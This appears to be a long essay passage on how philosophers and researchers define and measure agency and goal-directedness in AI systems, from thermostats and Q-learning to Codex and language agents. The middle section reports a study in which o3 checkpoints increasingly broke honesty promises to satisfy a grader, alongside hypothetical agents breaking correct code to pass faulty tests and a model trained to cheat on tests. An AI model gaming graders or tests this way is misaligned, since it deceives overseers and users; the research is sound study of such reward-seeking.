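Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure, based on Dennett's idea that a goal is worth ascribing if it helps to predict behaviour. The method starts with a candidate goal. For each level of success at that goal, it constructs a model policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. The score is how well the best of these policies predicts the system's behaviour, minus how well pure guessing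 would predict it.

Their mouse can see where the cheese is, and it has two options, towards and away. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model policy also goes towards it with probability 0.8, and the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that picks at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

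The maximum score rises with the number of choices and options, which makes scores from different tasks hard to compare. Easy goals also produce lower scores, because when many policies would succeed, success is weak evidence that the system was aiming at anything. In one experiment on a grid of 40 squares, the best possible policy for reaching a target area scored lower as the researchers enlarged the area.

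MacDermott and colleagues exclude trivial goals by defining goals over chosen features of the world and leaving out the system's own actions. If goals could include those actions, every system that behaves predictably would get the maximum score. They note that measuring a language model against the text it produces is therefore pointless. A score for the plain prompted model would have to be based on something its translation affects, such as whether the reader turns up on the date given in the letter.

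### Tests on language models

With a language model, there is a more practical difficulty. A model that fails at a task may be bad at it or may not be trying, and the two look the same in the results. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them by defining goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ the result of acting at random, and R_c the result it would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose that towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, that a model's ability to measure blocks is good enough for 17.4 cm, and that its towers average 16.6 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 1.6/2.4, or about 0.67. A clumsy model can score 1 by doing its best.

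The researchers used a simulated world of three to five blocks, and estimated R_c by testing each ability separately. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so repeating them improved accuracy. In another, it had to split blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible. A third version also required the model to build the towers, while the program replaced a fifth of its moves with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these.

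They ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task for each number of blocks. No model was clearly fully goal-directed on the two tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

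These models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The method also assumes that a model tries its hardest on the small tests of ability. If it doesn't, R_c is too low and the score too high. The method measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, but a model that skips the extra measurements may be very effectively pursuing a goal it learned in training, such as keeping its answers short.

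In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the network's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, move to a goal square on a grid. 97.3% of its moves were optimal on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

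The model succeeded every time when it needed a key to open a door, but the key distracted it when Arghal and colleagues removed the door. It still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. A goal from training may have been competing with the goal in the prompt.

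The researchers then trained small classifiers to reconstruct the network's map of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstructed maps were correct for around 70% of the squares and usually placed the goal close to its true position. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. Many errors may therefore come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

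That is suggestive, but some matches would occur by chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good on an open grid. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, which Arghal and colleagues attribute to picking a single square from a blurred map. Altering the model's internal activity changed its moves only when they altered every layer at once, so they don't claim that the maps cause the moves.

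Another recent study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), examined 946 plans that models wrote while playing Risk, a board game of conquest. Google's Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, Anthropic's Claude in 3.1%, Kimi in 1.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. Turns with plans that mentioned it gained an average of 5.2 territories, compared with 4.1 for the rest. But Gemini mentioned the objective more often when it was already winning, and a winning player can take more territory anyway. A system can also pursue a goal without mentioning it, as a chess engine does with checkmate.

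### Whether anyone can measure this objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that these measures can't be objective. They start with a mouse looking for cheese on a grid that has none. Every path is equally good, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering. MacDermott and colleagues give this mouse a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score on this grid, so all behaviour there is equally directed at cheese.

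They consider it a deeper problem that goals can be specified in any degree of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it would take the same path in each case. Adding a second mouse makes the analysis harder, because what each mouse should do depends on what the other will do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

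They argue that looking inside a system doesn't help, because many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's parameters. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the model the researcher chose.

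Arghal and colleagues partly answer the last point. They read the network's activity while it worked on a task, rather than its stored parameters, and could recover roughly where the goal was.

The best reply to the rest is that every score is relative to a stated goal and stated variables, but this doesn't make it arbitrary. MacDermott and colleagues say that their score measures how much evidence of goals the chosen variables provide, and that a lack of evidence doesn't mean a lack of goals. If the mouse scores 0 on a grid without cheese, we should test it on a grid with cheese.

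The problem of detail has a similar answer in Kenton and colleagues' method of changing an agent's environment and seeing whether its behaviour changes. "It wants this piece" and "it wants any piece" predict the same path until somebody swaps the cheese for another piece. An engineer who wonders whether Codex is trying to correct the invoices or only to make the tests pass can give it a faulty test. If it breaks correct billing code to satisfy the test, she has evidence that its goal is to pass the tests, and another engineer can repeat the experiment to check. No one can run every such experiment, so some ambiguity will remain, as it does with people.

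Rajcic and Søgaard anticipate this kind of reply. They are willing to treat the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. The two sides are therefore closer than Rajcic and Søgaard's title suggests. But the second mouse is still a problem, because agents like Codex increasingly work alongside people and other agents.

### Verdicts on the six cases

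Orseau and colleagues discuss a thermostat and a game-playing program, drawing on Dennett's examples. Kenton and colleagues discuss thermostats and frozen policies in general, and their verdict on the chess engine follows from that discussion. The remaining entries apply the tests to new cases.

| System | Does a goal predict it best? (Dennett, Orseau) | Would it adapt? (Kenton) | What would a score measure? (MacDermott) |
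|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline: the switching rule is just as simple | No, unless we include its designers | Keeping the room near 20 °C; high |
| Plain prompted model | Yes for a human reader, less clearly for a computer | Only if news in the prompt can change a policy | Little, unless we track what the translation leads to |
| Chatbot with history | Yes, especially over a long conversation | As above, and the user can supply the news | Effects on the user |
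| Fixed workflow | Only for the wording; the code predicts the steps | No: it would go on sending emails that never arrived | The wording of replies, as it has no choice of steps |
| Codex in an agent loop | Yes | As for the plain model, and test results also bring news | Whether the tests pass, or whether invoices are right |
| Chess engine | Yes, the clearest case | No, though its training process would | Winning; high |

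The accounts disagree about the chess engine even though they predict the same behaviour. If the rules changed so that the checkmated player wins, everyone would expect the engine to keep delivering checkmate and losing. For Dennett, the best way to predict its moves would still be to treat it as trying to give checkmate. Kenton and colleagues would say that it was the training process that aimed at winning, and that the engine only carries out the resulting policy.

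## Agency as learned goals and acting for reasons

On Dennett's account, if two chess engines play the same moves, either both are agents or neither is, whatever produced those moves. Many philosophers of action think that whether a movement is an action depends on what produced it. A woman who raises her arm to vote may move in the same way as a woman whose arm jerks up in a spasm, but only the first has done something.

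### Reasons as causes

Donald Davidson gave the idea of acting for reasons its standard form in 1963. On his account, an action is something a person does because of a belief and a desire, in the sense that the belief and desire cause it. Suppose Anna opens a window. She wants cool air and believes that opening the window will let some in. She also wants to annoy her flatmate, who hates draughts, and believes that opening the window will do that too. Her action would make sense given either pair, but she may have acted on only one of them. Davidson argued that the pair she acted on is the one that caused her to open the window.

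As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the standard view that agents act intentionally doesn't depend on this causal theory. Davidson found a hard case for the theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused him to let go, but he didn't do it on purpose. So for an action to be intentional, the belief and desire have to cause it in the right way, and philosophers still disagree about what that way is.

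Both parts of the theory are hard to apply to a program. For Codex to edit the billing code for a reason, something has to serve as a desire for correct invoices and a belief about where the fault is, and these have to produce the edit in the right way. If the word "invoice" in the prompt merely made a familiar line of code more probable, that would be closer to the climber's nerves than to a reason. The theory is hard to apply to people too. *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action* argues that it is far from obvious where beliefs, desires and intentions fit into the processes described by current scientific models of decision-making.

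### The bird and the red pellets

The philosopher Fred Dretske wanted to explain how a thought can cause behaviour in virtue of what the thought is about, and his explanation is simple enough to apply to a bird. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, states it as three conditions that make an output of type B an action:

1. The system has internal states of some type R that correlate with E, a feature of the environment.
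2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

Suppose a bird has a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in view. It pecks at things as it explores, the red pellets taste good, and it learns to peck whenever it is in that state. The third condition holds because the bird would not have learned this if the state had occurred when pebbles were in view instead. What the state indicates therefore helps explain why the bird pecks. Dretske concludes that the state has become something like a belief that red pellets are there, which now governs the bird's behaviour.

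These conditions exclude the thermostat. It has an internal state that correlates with a cold room and turns the heating on, but an engineer made that connection and the thermostat did not learn it. Dennett asked why it should matter whether learning, evolution or a designer made the connection. One answer is that without a learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin calls this answer simple but unsatisfying. He suggests adding that an agent needs some independence from what its designer knew, then grants Dretske the point to examine a different weakness.

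(Dretske himself wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and an artificial thing can't be a product of learning. His own 1988 book had discussed networks that learn.)

### An image classifier that pursues nothing

The weakness of Dretske's conditions is that AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that assigns images to 1,000 categories, meets all three. For each training image, AlexNet gave every category a probability, and the training algorithm then adjusted the network to make the correct label more probable next time. Eventually some pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlated with pictures of pandas and caused the output "panda", and training preserved this connection because of the correlation.

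But AlexNet has no goal. It has a function, as a heart does, which it can perform well or badly. Butlin argues that having a function is not the same as having a goal, and that AlexNet has only a function because of the way it learned. In supervised learning, the feedback specifies the correct output for each input, and outputs don't affect later inputs. If AlexNet mislabels a picture, the next picture will be the same as if it had been right.

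In reinforcement learning, the system gets a reward, but nobody tells it which output would have been best, and its outputs affect the situation it faces next. To do well over a whole game, it has to learn to reach positions from which it can score.

Butlin therefore proposes an "instrumental view". An entity is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. An output has instrumental value when it makes a later good outcome reachable. The process must use information about how outputs lead to new inputs, and its function must be to promote some kind of feedback over a whole episode, such as a game. AlexNet learns, but not in this way, so it isn't an agent on this view. Neither is a robot that follows an efficient route its programmer wrote out for one particular maze,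 because it didn't learn the useful steps it takes.

### How a key comes to be worth more than a coin

An example shows how a system can learn instrumental value. Suppose a program plays a game that starts in a hall. It can take a coin, which earns 3 points and ends the game, or a key, which earns no points but opens a vault. In the vault it can open a chest, which earns 10 points and also ends the game.

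In a method called Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect if it takes action a in state s. After each action it computes an error,

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for slightly less. It then adjusts Q(s, a) to remove part of the error. Let γ be 0.9, let the program correct half of each error, and let every estimate start at 0. The program sometimes acts at random, or it might never find the vault.

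On its first run through the vault, the key earns nothing and leads to a state whose estimate is still 0, so nothing changes. Opening the chest gives an error of 10, and the chest's estimate rises to 5. On the second run, the key leads to a state that now looks valuable. Its error is

0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5

so the key's estimate rises to 2.25, although the key itself has never earned a point.

| Run through the vault | Estimate for taking the key | Estimate for opening the chest |
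|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

After the third run, the key's estimate is higher than the coin's, which never goes above 3. Credit for the chest has passed back one step, to the key. In a longer game it would pass back further, to whatever action led to the key.

Butlin has this kind of process in mind. His example is DQN, a system that combined Q-learning with a neural network and reached human-level performance on Atari video games. It received the screen pixels and the score, but no instructions about which button to press.

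Suppose an engineer now trains a second program by supervised learning to copy the first, using examples such as "hall: take the key". The copy plays identically, but Butlin says it isn't an agent, because nothing in its own training depended on what the key leads to. He likewise accepts that if a perfect replica of an adult human formed by chance in a swamp, it would not immediately be an agent.

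Many readers will find that hard to accept, and an obvious alternative is to look at how a system reasons when it acts. Butlin replies that this wouldn't separate DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. His view explains well why a system has its policy. It is less useful to someone who only wants to predict what the two programs will do, because nobody could tell from their play in any position which one is the agent.

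The same emphasis on history makes the frozen chess engine an agent on Butlin's view. Butlin rejects the idea that a system stops being an agent when it can no longer learn, because the engine's moves still result from the right kind of learning. Kenton and colleagues also trace the engine's moves back to its training, but conclude that the training process is the agent. A chess program of the kind Dennett wrote about in 1971 isn't an agent on Butlin's view if its programmers supplied everything it plans with, even if it plans many moves ahead.

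### Searching ahead

Q-learning is slow to adjust when a goal loses its value. Suppose the estimates have settled at 9 for the key and 10 for the chest, and somebody then empties the chest. The program will go for the key four more times before its estimate for the key drops below 3 and it takes the coin instead. It finds the chest empty on every run, but the loss affects the key's estimate only gradually, just as the reward did.

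Another kind of system learns a model of its environment. Butlin describes an algorithm, R-Max, that keeps one table of the states each action is likely to lead to and another of the reward to expect in each state. Before acting, it works through the possible sequences of actions over a fixed number of steps and picks the first action in the best sequence. Such a system needs to correct only one entry, the reward for the chest, for its calculation to favour the coin on the next run.

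In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons. The parallel with Davidson is fairly close, since the table of what leads to what functions as a set of beliefs, the table of rewards functions as desires, and the two together cause the action. Butlin's account requires less than Dung's, because a system can choose by searching ahead without reflecting on whether its reasons are good.

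### Three stages in training a language model

A language model goes through several kinds of training, and the instrumental view gives a different verdict at each stage.

The first stage is predicting text. The feedback is the word that came next, and the next passage of training text is the same whatever the network predicted. Butlin therefore considers a model with only this training essentially like AlexNet, and not an agent. In use, each word the model produces becomes part of its input, but it can't have learned to use this, because its outputs never affected its inputs during training. He adds that such a model could still be an important step towards an agent. A chatbot that can predict how a user will respond to each possible reply has part of what it needs to search ahead. It would also have to evaluate the resulting conversations and choose its reply based on that evaluation.

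In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards whole replies that people would rate highly. Butlin discusses such models in a later paper, *The Agency in Language Agents*. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, university slides on that paper and the work it answers, he accepts that this training makes a chatbot sensitive to instrumental value at the level of tokens. For example, an early sentence can be valuable because it makes a good ending possible. But the training scores each reply separately, so the model may learn nothing about steering the user towards a better outcome ten messages later.

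The third stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. The model searches, reads and edits files, and gets its reward at the end if, for example, the tests pass. Opening `billing.py` then resembles taking the key, because it brings no reward by itself but leads to a state from which the model can fix the invoices. Developers usually train the model without Q-values, by making the outputs in a successful run more probable and those in a failed run less probable. That doesn't seem to matter for the instrumental view, since Butlin also accepts a simpler method that averages the total reward following each action without representing which state the action leads to.

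Unlike the other accounts so far, this view has the surprising consequence that whether a plain prompted model is an agent depends on its training. If two models each translated the same German letter into the same English, in one call with no tools, only the one trained with reinforcement learning would be an agent.

### What the training instils

Butlin says that a system of the right kind has greater reward as its goal, in the sense that it produces its outputs because of what they contributed to reward during training. We can't predict from this what the system will do when reward and the designer's intention differ. In a well-known example, a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level learned to run to the right.

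An automated grader scores a language model's outputs during training. The model could learn to do what its users want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. Both lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about the grader.

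They make two copies of a model and continue training each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain way of writing code and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. The documents describe only what each party likes and never show an AI system complying. If R is how often a copy uses some feature f of the code, the measure is

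R(grader likes f, users dislike it) − R(grader dislikes f, users like it)

A positive difference means that the model favours the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues don't simply state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may detect the test and give whatever response the tester seems to want. They checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or the company's leadership. In a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

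They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor that it would be honest and can complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership prefers honesty | Promises broken when the preferences are swapped |
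|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader over users or leadership also rose on average during the run. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties, such as users and leadership, against each other. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

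This is better evidence about goals than a high score on a task, because the experiment changes a belief and the behaviour changes with it. On Davidson's account, someone who wants the grader's approval would behave this way after learning what the grader approves of. The 87% calls for some caution because it was close to the rate before the model read any documents. The main effect was that documents describing a grader that rewards honesty lowered the rate. Training on documents is also an imprecise way to change a belief, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that something else in the texts favoured one side.

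The results do not show why the model follows the grader. It might value approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as keeping its developers from modifying it. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to cover both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several neighbouring motivations are at least as plausible as a desire for reward. The findings also apply only to the tasks tested and to unfinished versions of o3, not the model OpenAI released. A model can be reward-seeking in a coding task and not in ordinary conversation, so the 87% cannot be taken as the strength of a single goal that o3 always has.

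### Goals written in a file

Some systems store their goals as written text, where they are easier to find than in a network. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss "language agents", which are language models inside software that records the system's observations, beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary English. They argue that the sentences recorded as beliefs and desires really are beliefs and desires because of how the software uses them. It adds observations to the beliefs, then has the model form a plan from the beliefs and desires, and the plan determines what the system does.

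Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town from 2023 whose 25 residents are language agents. One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program passed this goal to the model together with important memories. The resident met all the others, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers to plan the party.

On one popular theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner fits this well, since little else connects its many conversations besides the party. Dennett's intentional stance gives the same result. On another theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of it, so a system without conscious experience has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept this but think that most theories of desire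 don't require consciousness.

Codex's prompt contains the programmer's report, and its earlier output, such as the diagnosis of the fault, remains in the history and affects the next step. Neither text is in a file headed "desires", but one can change either and see whether the run changes in a sensible way, which is an advantage over looking for desires in a person's brain. In an earlier paper, *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote only that language agents "function as though they have desires and beliefs". The stronger claim, that they do have them, needs the further premise that functioning in this way is enough.

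They also need to explain why a puppet has no beliefs, since a good puppeteer can make it behave as if it did. The slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* answer that a thing has no mind if each of its movements is explained by someone else's beliefs and desires about that movement. This rules out the puppet but not the party planner, because no designer had any beliefs about the planner's particular conversations. The complaints workflow falls in between, because its designer's intentions explain why it drafts a reply before checking it, but not why a reply apologises for a broken glass.

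A desire also has to motivate action, and a model's stated preferences may not. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, researchers asked seven language models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes and found consistent preferences. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as a short persuasive essay, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the piece won a competition. No model wrote reliably better for the outcomes it had said it preferred, but all of them could write better when the prompt told them to try harder. The models may have doubted that the outcomes were real, though the researchers point out that outcomes such as funding a bioweapon did make the writing worse in the same kind of prompt.

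So a sentence such as "I prefer to save pandas" may have little influence on what a model does, while an instruction in the prompt may have a lot. The role of a stored sentence therefore needs to be checked. This doesn't refute Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, whose argument concerns goals that a program stores and uses.

### Goals without desires

*The Agency in Language Agents* is Butlin's reply to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. Its abstract, partly reprinted on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophical work, begins with the worry that language agents may not be agents, because they select their outputs by querying language models. According to the slides, he eventually agrees that the Smallville residents are agents. Their memory and their reflection on it let them learn, as they go, which outputs help with their goals. Learning can therefore take place in stored text as well as in the network's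 parameters. The clearest case is Reflexion, in which the system evaluates its own attempts to improve the next one.

But Butlin denies that a stored goal is automatically a desire. He borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man in a state that makes him turn on every radio he comes across. The man doesn't want music or news and sees nothing good in the radio being on. His state combines with his beliefs to cause action, as a desire would, but it seems to give him no reason to turn on radios.

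*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* lists two conditions that Butlin adds to exclude such cases. First, the system must use the goal in practical reasoning, through a process whose function is to select actions that serve its goals. A network that learned only to continue text might produce sentences that look like such reasoning without acquiring a process that has this function. Second, the system must acquire and revise its desires through processes that tend to make them fit together, as a person does when they give up an ambition after repeated failure. The Smallville residents fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals and they reflect only on their memories.

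The first condition is reasonable, and reinforcement learning on long tasks makes it more likely that a model like the one in Codex meets it. The second is harder to assess because, although it describes how human desires usually develop, someone with a single fixed desire from birth would still seem to desire something. On Butlin's view, a system that fails the second condition can still be an agent. Codex can have the goal of fixing the invoices, and act on it, without wanting anything in the way the programmer wants to go home.

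### Goals that undermine one another

Nicholas Shea thinks that something like Butlin's second condition matters for agency itself. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (April 2026), he argued that an agent needs mechanisms that prevent it from acting against its own goals. His example is a guest at a buffet who wants to eat a lot and also wants his friends to think well of him. If the guest restrains himself at one moment and gorges at the next, he may achieve neither goal. He has to weigh the two goals against each other in a fairly stable way, and skill at working out how best to pursue each one separately won't help him.

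Accounts based on behaviour already take coherence into account. If a system constantly undid its own work, nobody could predict it well by ascribing goals to it, so it would score low as an agent. Accounts based on goals inside the system don't guarantee coherence, because a system could have ten well-represented goals and an excellent planner but never get anything done. Shea therefore proposes coherence as a further dimension of agency, which becomes more important as the machinery for pursuing goals becomes more complex.

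This fits a long run of Codex well. Suppose the programmer asks it to remove duplicated code and not to break older programs that use the billing code. Codex deletes an old function to satisfy the first request, restores it twenty steps later to satisfy the second, then notices the duplication and deletes it again. Each edit has a sensible reason. The history in the prompt should prevent this, and perhaps so should what the model learned from being rewarded only for finished tasks. If the harness shortens the history and drops the reason for restoring the function, it removes the first safeguard.

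The chess engine hardly needs such mechanisms, because everything it does serves the one goal of winning. That description seems right, though it means a simple system can be more coherent than a person. Shea treats coherence as one dimension among several, so this doesn't make the engine more of an agent overall. Coherence also doesn't guarantee good goals, since a model that always put its grader first would be very coherent.

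### Where this leaves the six cases

Only some of these verdicts come from the philosophers themselves. Butlin discusses thermostats, frozen policies and language models in general terms, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss systems like those in Smallville. The other verdicts come from applying their accounts to new cases.

| System | Dretske's three conditions | Butlin's instrumental view | Beliefs and desires that cause action |
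|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Fails: an engineer made the connection | Not an agent | None, except on very loose theories |
| Plain prompted model | Meets them, as AlexNet does | Not after text prediction alone; arguably yes after reinforcement learning | The request may act like a desire for one reply |
| Chatbot with history | Meets them | As above, and more clearly if training rewarded whole conversations | The history can act like a set of beliefs |
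| Fixed workflow | Only the model inside it does | The model may qualify, but the program never learned its order of steps | The designer's beliefs and desires explain the steps |
| Codex in an agent loop | Meets them | Agent, if its model learned from tasks with many steps | Stored text plays both roles; Butlin would doubt the desires |
| Chess engine | Meets them | Agent, even though its policy is frozen | Something similar, if it searches ahead |

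Dretske's conditions are too weak to distinguish between the five systems that contain a trained network, which is the same complaint Butlin makes about AlexNet. Butlin's own view does distinguish between them, but applying it to a product requires knowing how the developer trained the model. The record of a run doesn't contain that information, although it was enough to tell whether a chat product had used a loop.

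## The case that language models are not agents

On Butlin's instrumental view, a system can be an agent even if its developers chose the reward used to train it. But several philosophers think language models are not agents, because people supply whatever goals a model has and nothing happens to the model if it fails.

### A boundary, a source of activity and norms

The most detailed version of this view predates language models and starts from biology. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde objected that most definitions of an agent rely on words such as "goal" and "action", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. They found that the definitions shared the idea of a system doing something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. From this they derived three conditions, all of which a system must meet to count as an agent.

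Individuality means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. Anyone can call a desk, a lamp and a computer "the workplace", but nothing in those objects makes them one thing. If an observer has to draw the boundary, we have to explain what makes the observer one thing, and so on without end.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of its activity. This can't just mean that it supplies the energy, because a gliding bird uses the wind's. Statistics don't capture it well either, because a person who dives off a cliff moves almost exactly like one who falls. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on the idea that an agent changes the terms on which it and its environment affect each other. If S is the state of the system, E the state of the environment and Q the set of conditions on their interaction, then

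dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)  
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)  
Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

The top two lines apply equally to the system and the environment. The last line applies only to the agent, and says that for some period T, changes in the agent's own state alter one of the conditions, p. For example, a diver's leg muscles end her contact with the rock, and gravity then causes nearly all of her motion.

Normativity means that the system regulates these changes by norms of its own, so that it can fail by its own standard. A planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature. Barandiaran and colleagues show with examples that a system can meet one or two of the conditions without being an agent:

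| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium qualifies because of how it is organised. Its chemical reactions produce its membrane, and the membrane holds the reactions together. Each process in this network depends on at least one other and sustains at least one other, and each would run down alone. This organisation gives the bacterium a boundary that no observer has to draw, although critics argue that even these conditions depend on an observer's prior choices. It also gives the bacterium norms, because sugar keeps the network going and poison destroys it. When the bacterium moves towards sugar by changing how its flagella rotate, it changes its relation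 to its environment in a way that helps it maintain itself.

Being alive is therefore enough for agency, but Barandiaran and colleagues don't require it. The network could also consist of habits or patterns of brain activity, which helps explain how people who risk their lives for a cause can count as agents. They exclude systems that only optimise a function somebody else has fixed. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still traces agency from self-maintaining protocells up to human autonomy.

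### ChatGPT on the three conditions

In *Transforming Agency* (2024, since revised), Barandiaran and Almendros apply their conditions for agency to ChatGPT and conclude that it is not an agent. They accept that a functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, would find it hard to deny that ChatGPT is one. It can infer from a forecast of rain that you should take an umbrella, and a functionalist counts that sort of inference as thinking.

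ChatGPT doesn't meet the individuality condition because it doesn't produce or maintain itself. It doesn't meet the normativity condition because engineers defined the error that its training reduces, and because bad answers don't put it in danger of falling apart. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often find the mistakes in its answer when asked, but doesn't do so unprompted. The model's output has the structure of purposeful writing because it learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes.

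They think ChatGPT partly meets the asymmetry condition. A prompt starts it, and it produces its answer through a fixed, though probabilistic, process. But each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so it can change its own later output.

Developers strengthen this effect by adding memory, planning, self-criticism, tools and other agents. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and acts on notes and photographs. With these additions, more of the system's activity originates within it, but it still doesn't maintain itself or set its own norms, so on this account it isn't an agent.

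They also doubted such systems on practical grounds, because small errors add up when no human is there to catch them. If a cook has an independent 98% chance of getting each of 50 steps right, the chance of getting them all right is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". They don't think it is trivial, and they reject the popular label "stochastic parrot", partly because parrots are agents. ChatGPT's training compressed an enormous amount of human writing into a form that a reader can question in ordinary language. It can also carry out instructions, since so much of the digital world runs on text. Users supply part of the exchange, as people do when they imagine an absent friend's replies, so they can have a real experience of conversation with no agent on the other side.

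The person using a language model is still an agent, and the model can extend what she does. It may help her as an assistant would, or extend her thinking as a notebook does. Barandiaran and Almendros add another possibility, "midtended" agency, which lies between intention inside the head and the use of passive tools. For example, a programmer types the first line of a function, and the software suggests the rest before she has quite worked it out. She recognises the suggestion as what she meant and keeps it. Her intention formed partly in the software, but she is the only agent involved.

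That describes autocomplete convincingly. It fits Codex less well when the programmer reads only the final message, because she took no part in most of the decisions.

### Whether anything is up to the system

A test from van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, requires neither life nor consciousness. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent is a system that things can be up to. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. It isn't up to a Mars rover whether it explores.
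2. What is up to an agent always depends on its accessible history, its environment and its adaptive repertoire, meaning the ways it can act, which it can add to. Its actions and goals affect these in turn.
3. An agent can form new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. A capuchin monkey that learns to crack open food with a stone may go on to try the stone on other objects.
4. No existing system built on a language model has all of this.
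5. So no such system is an agent yet.

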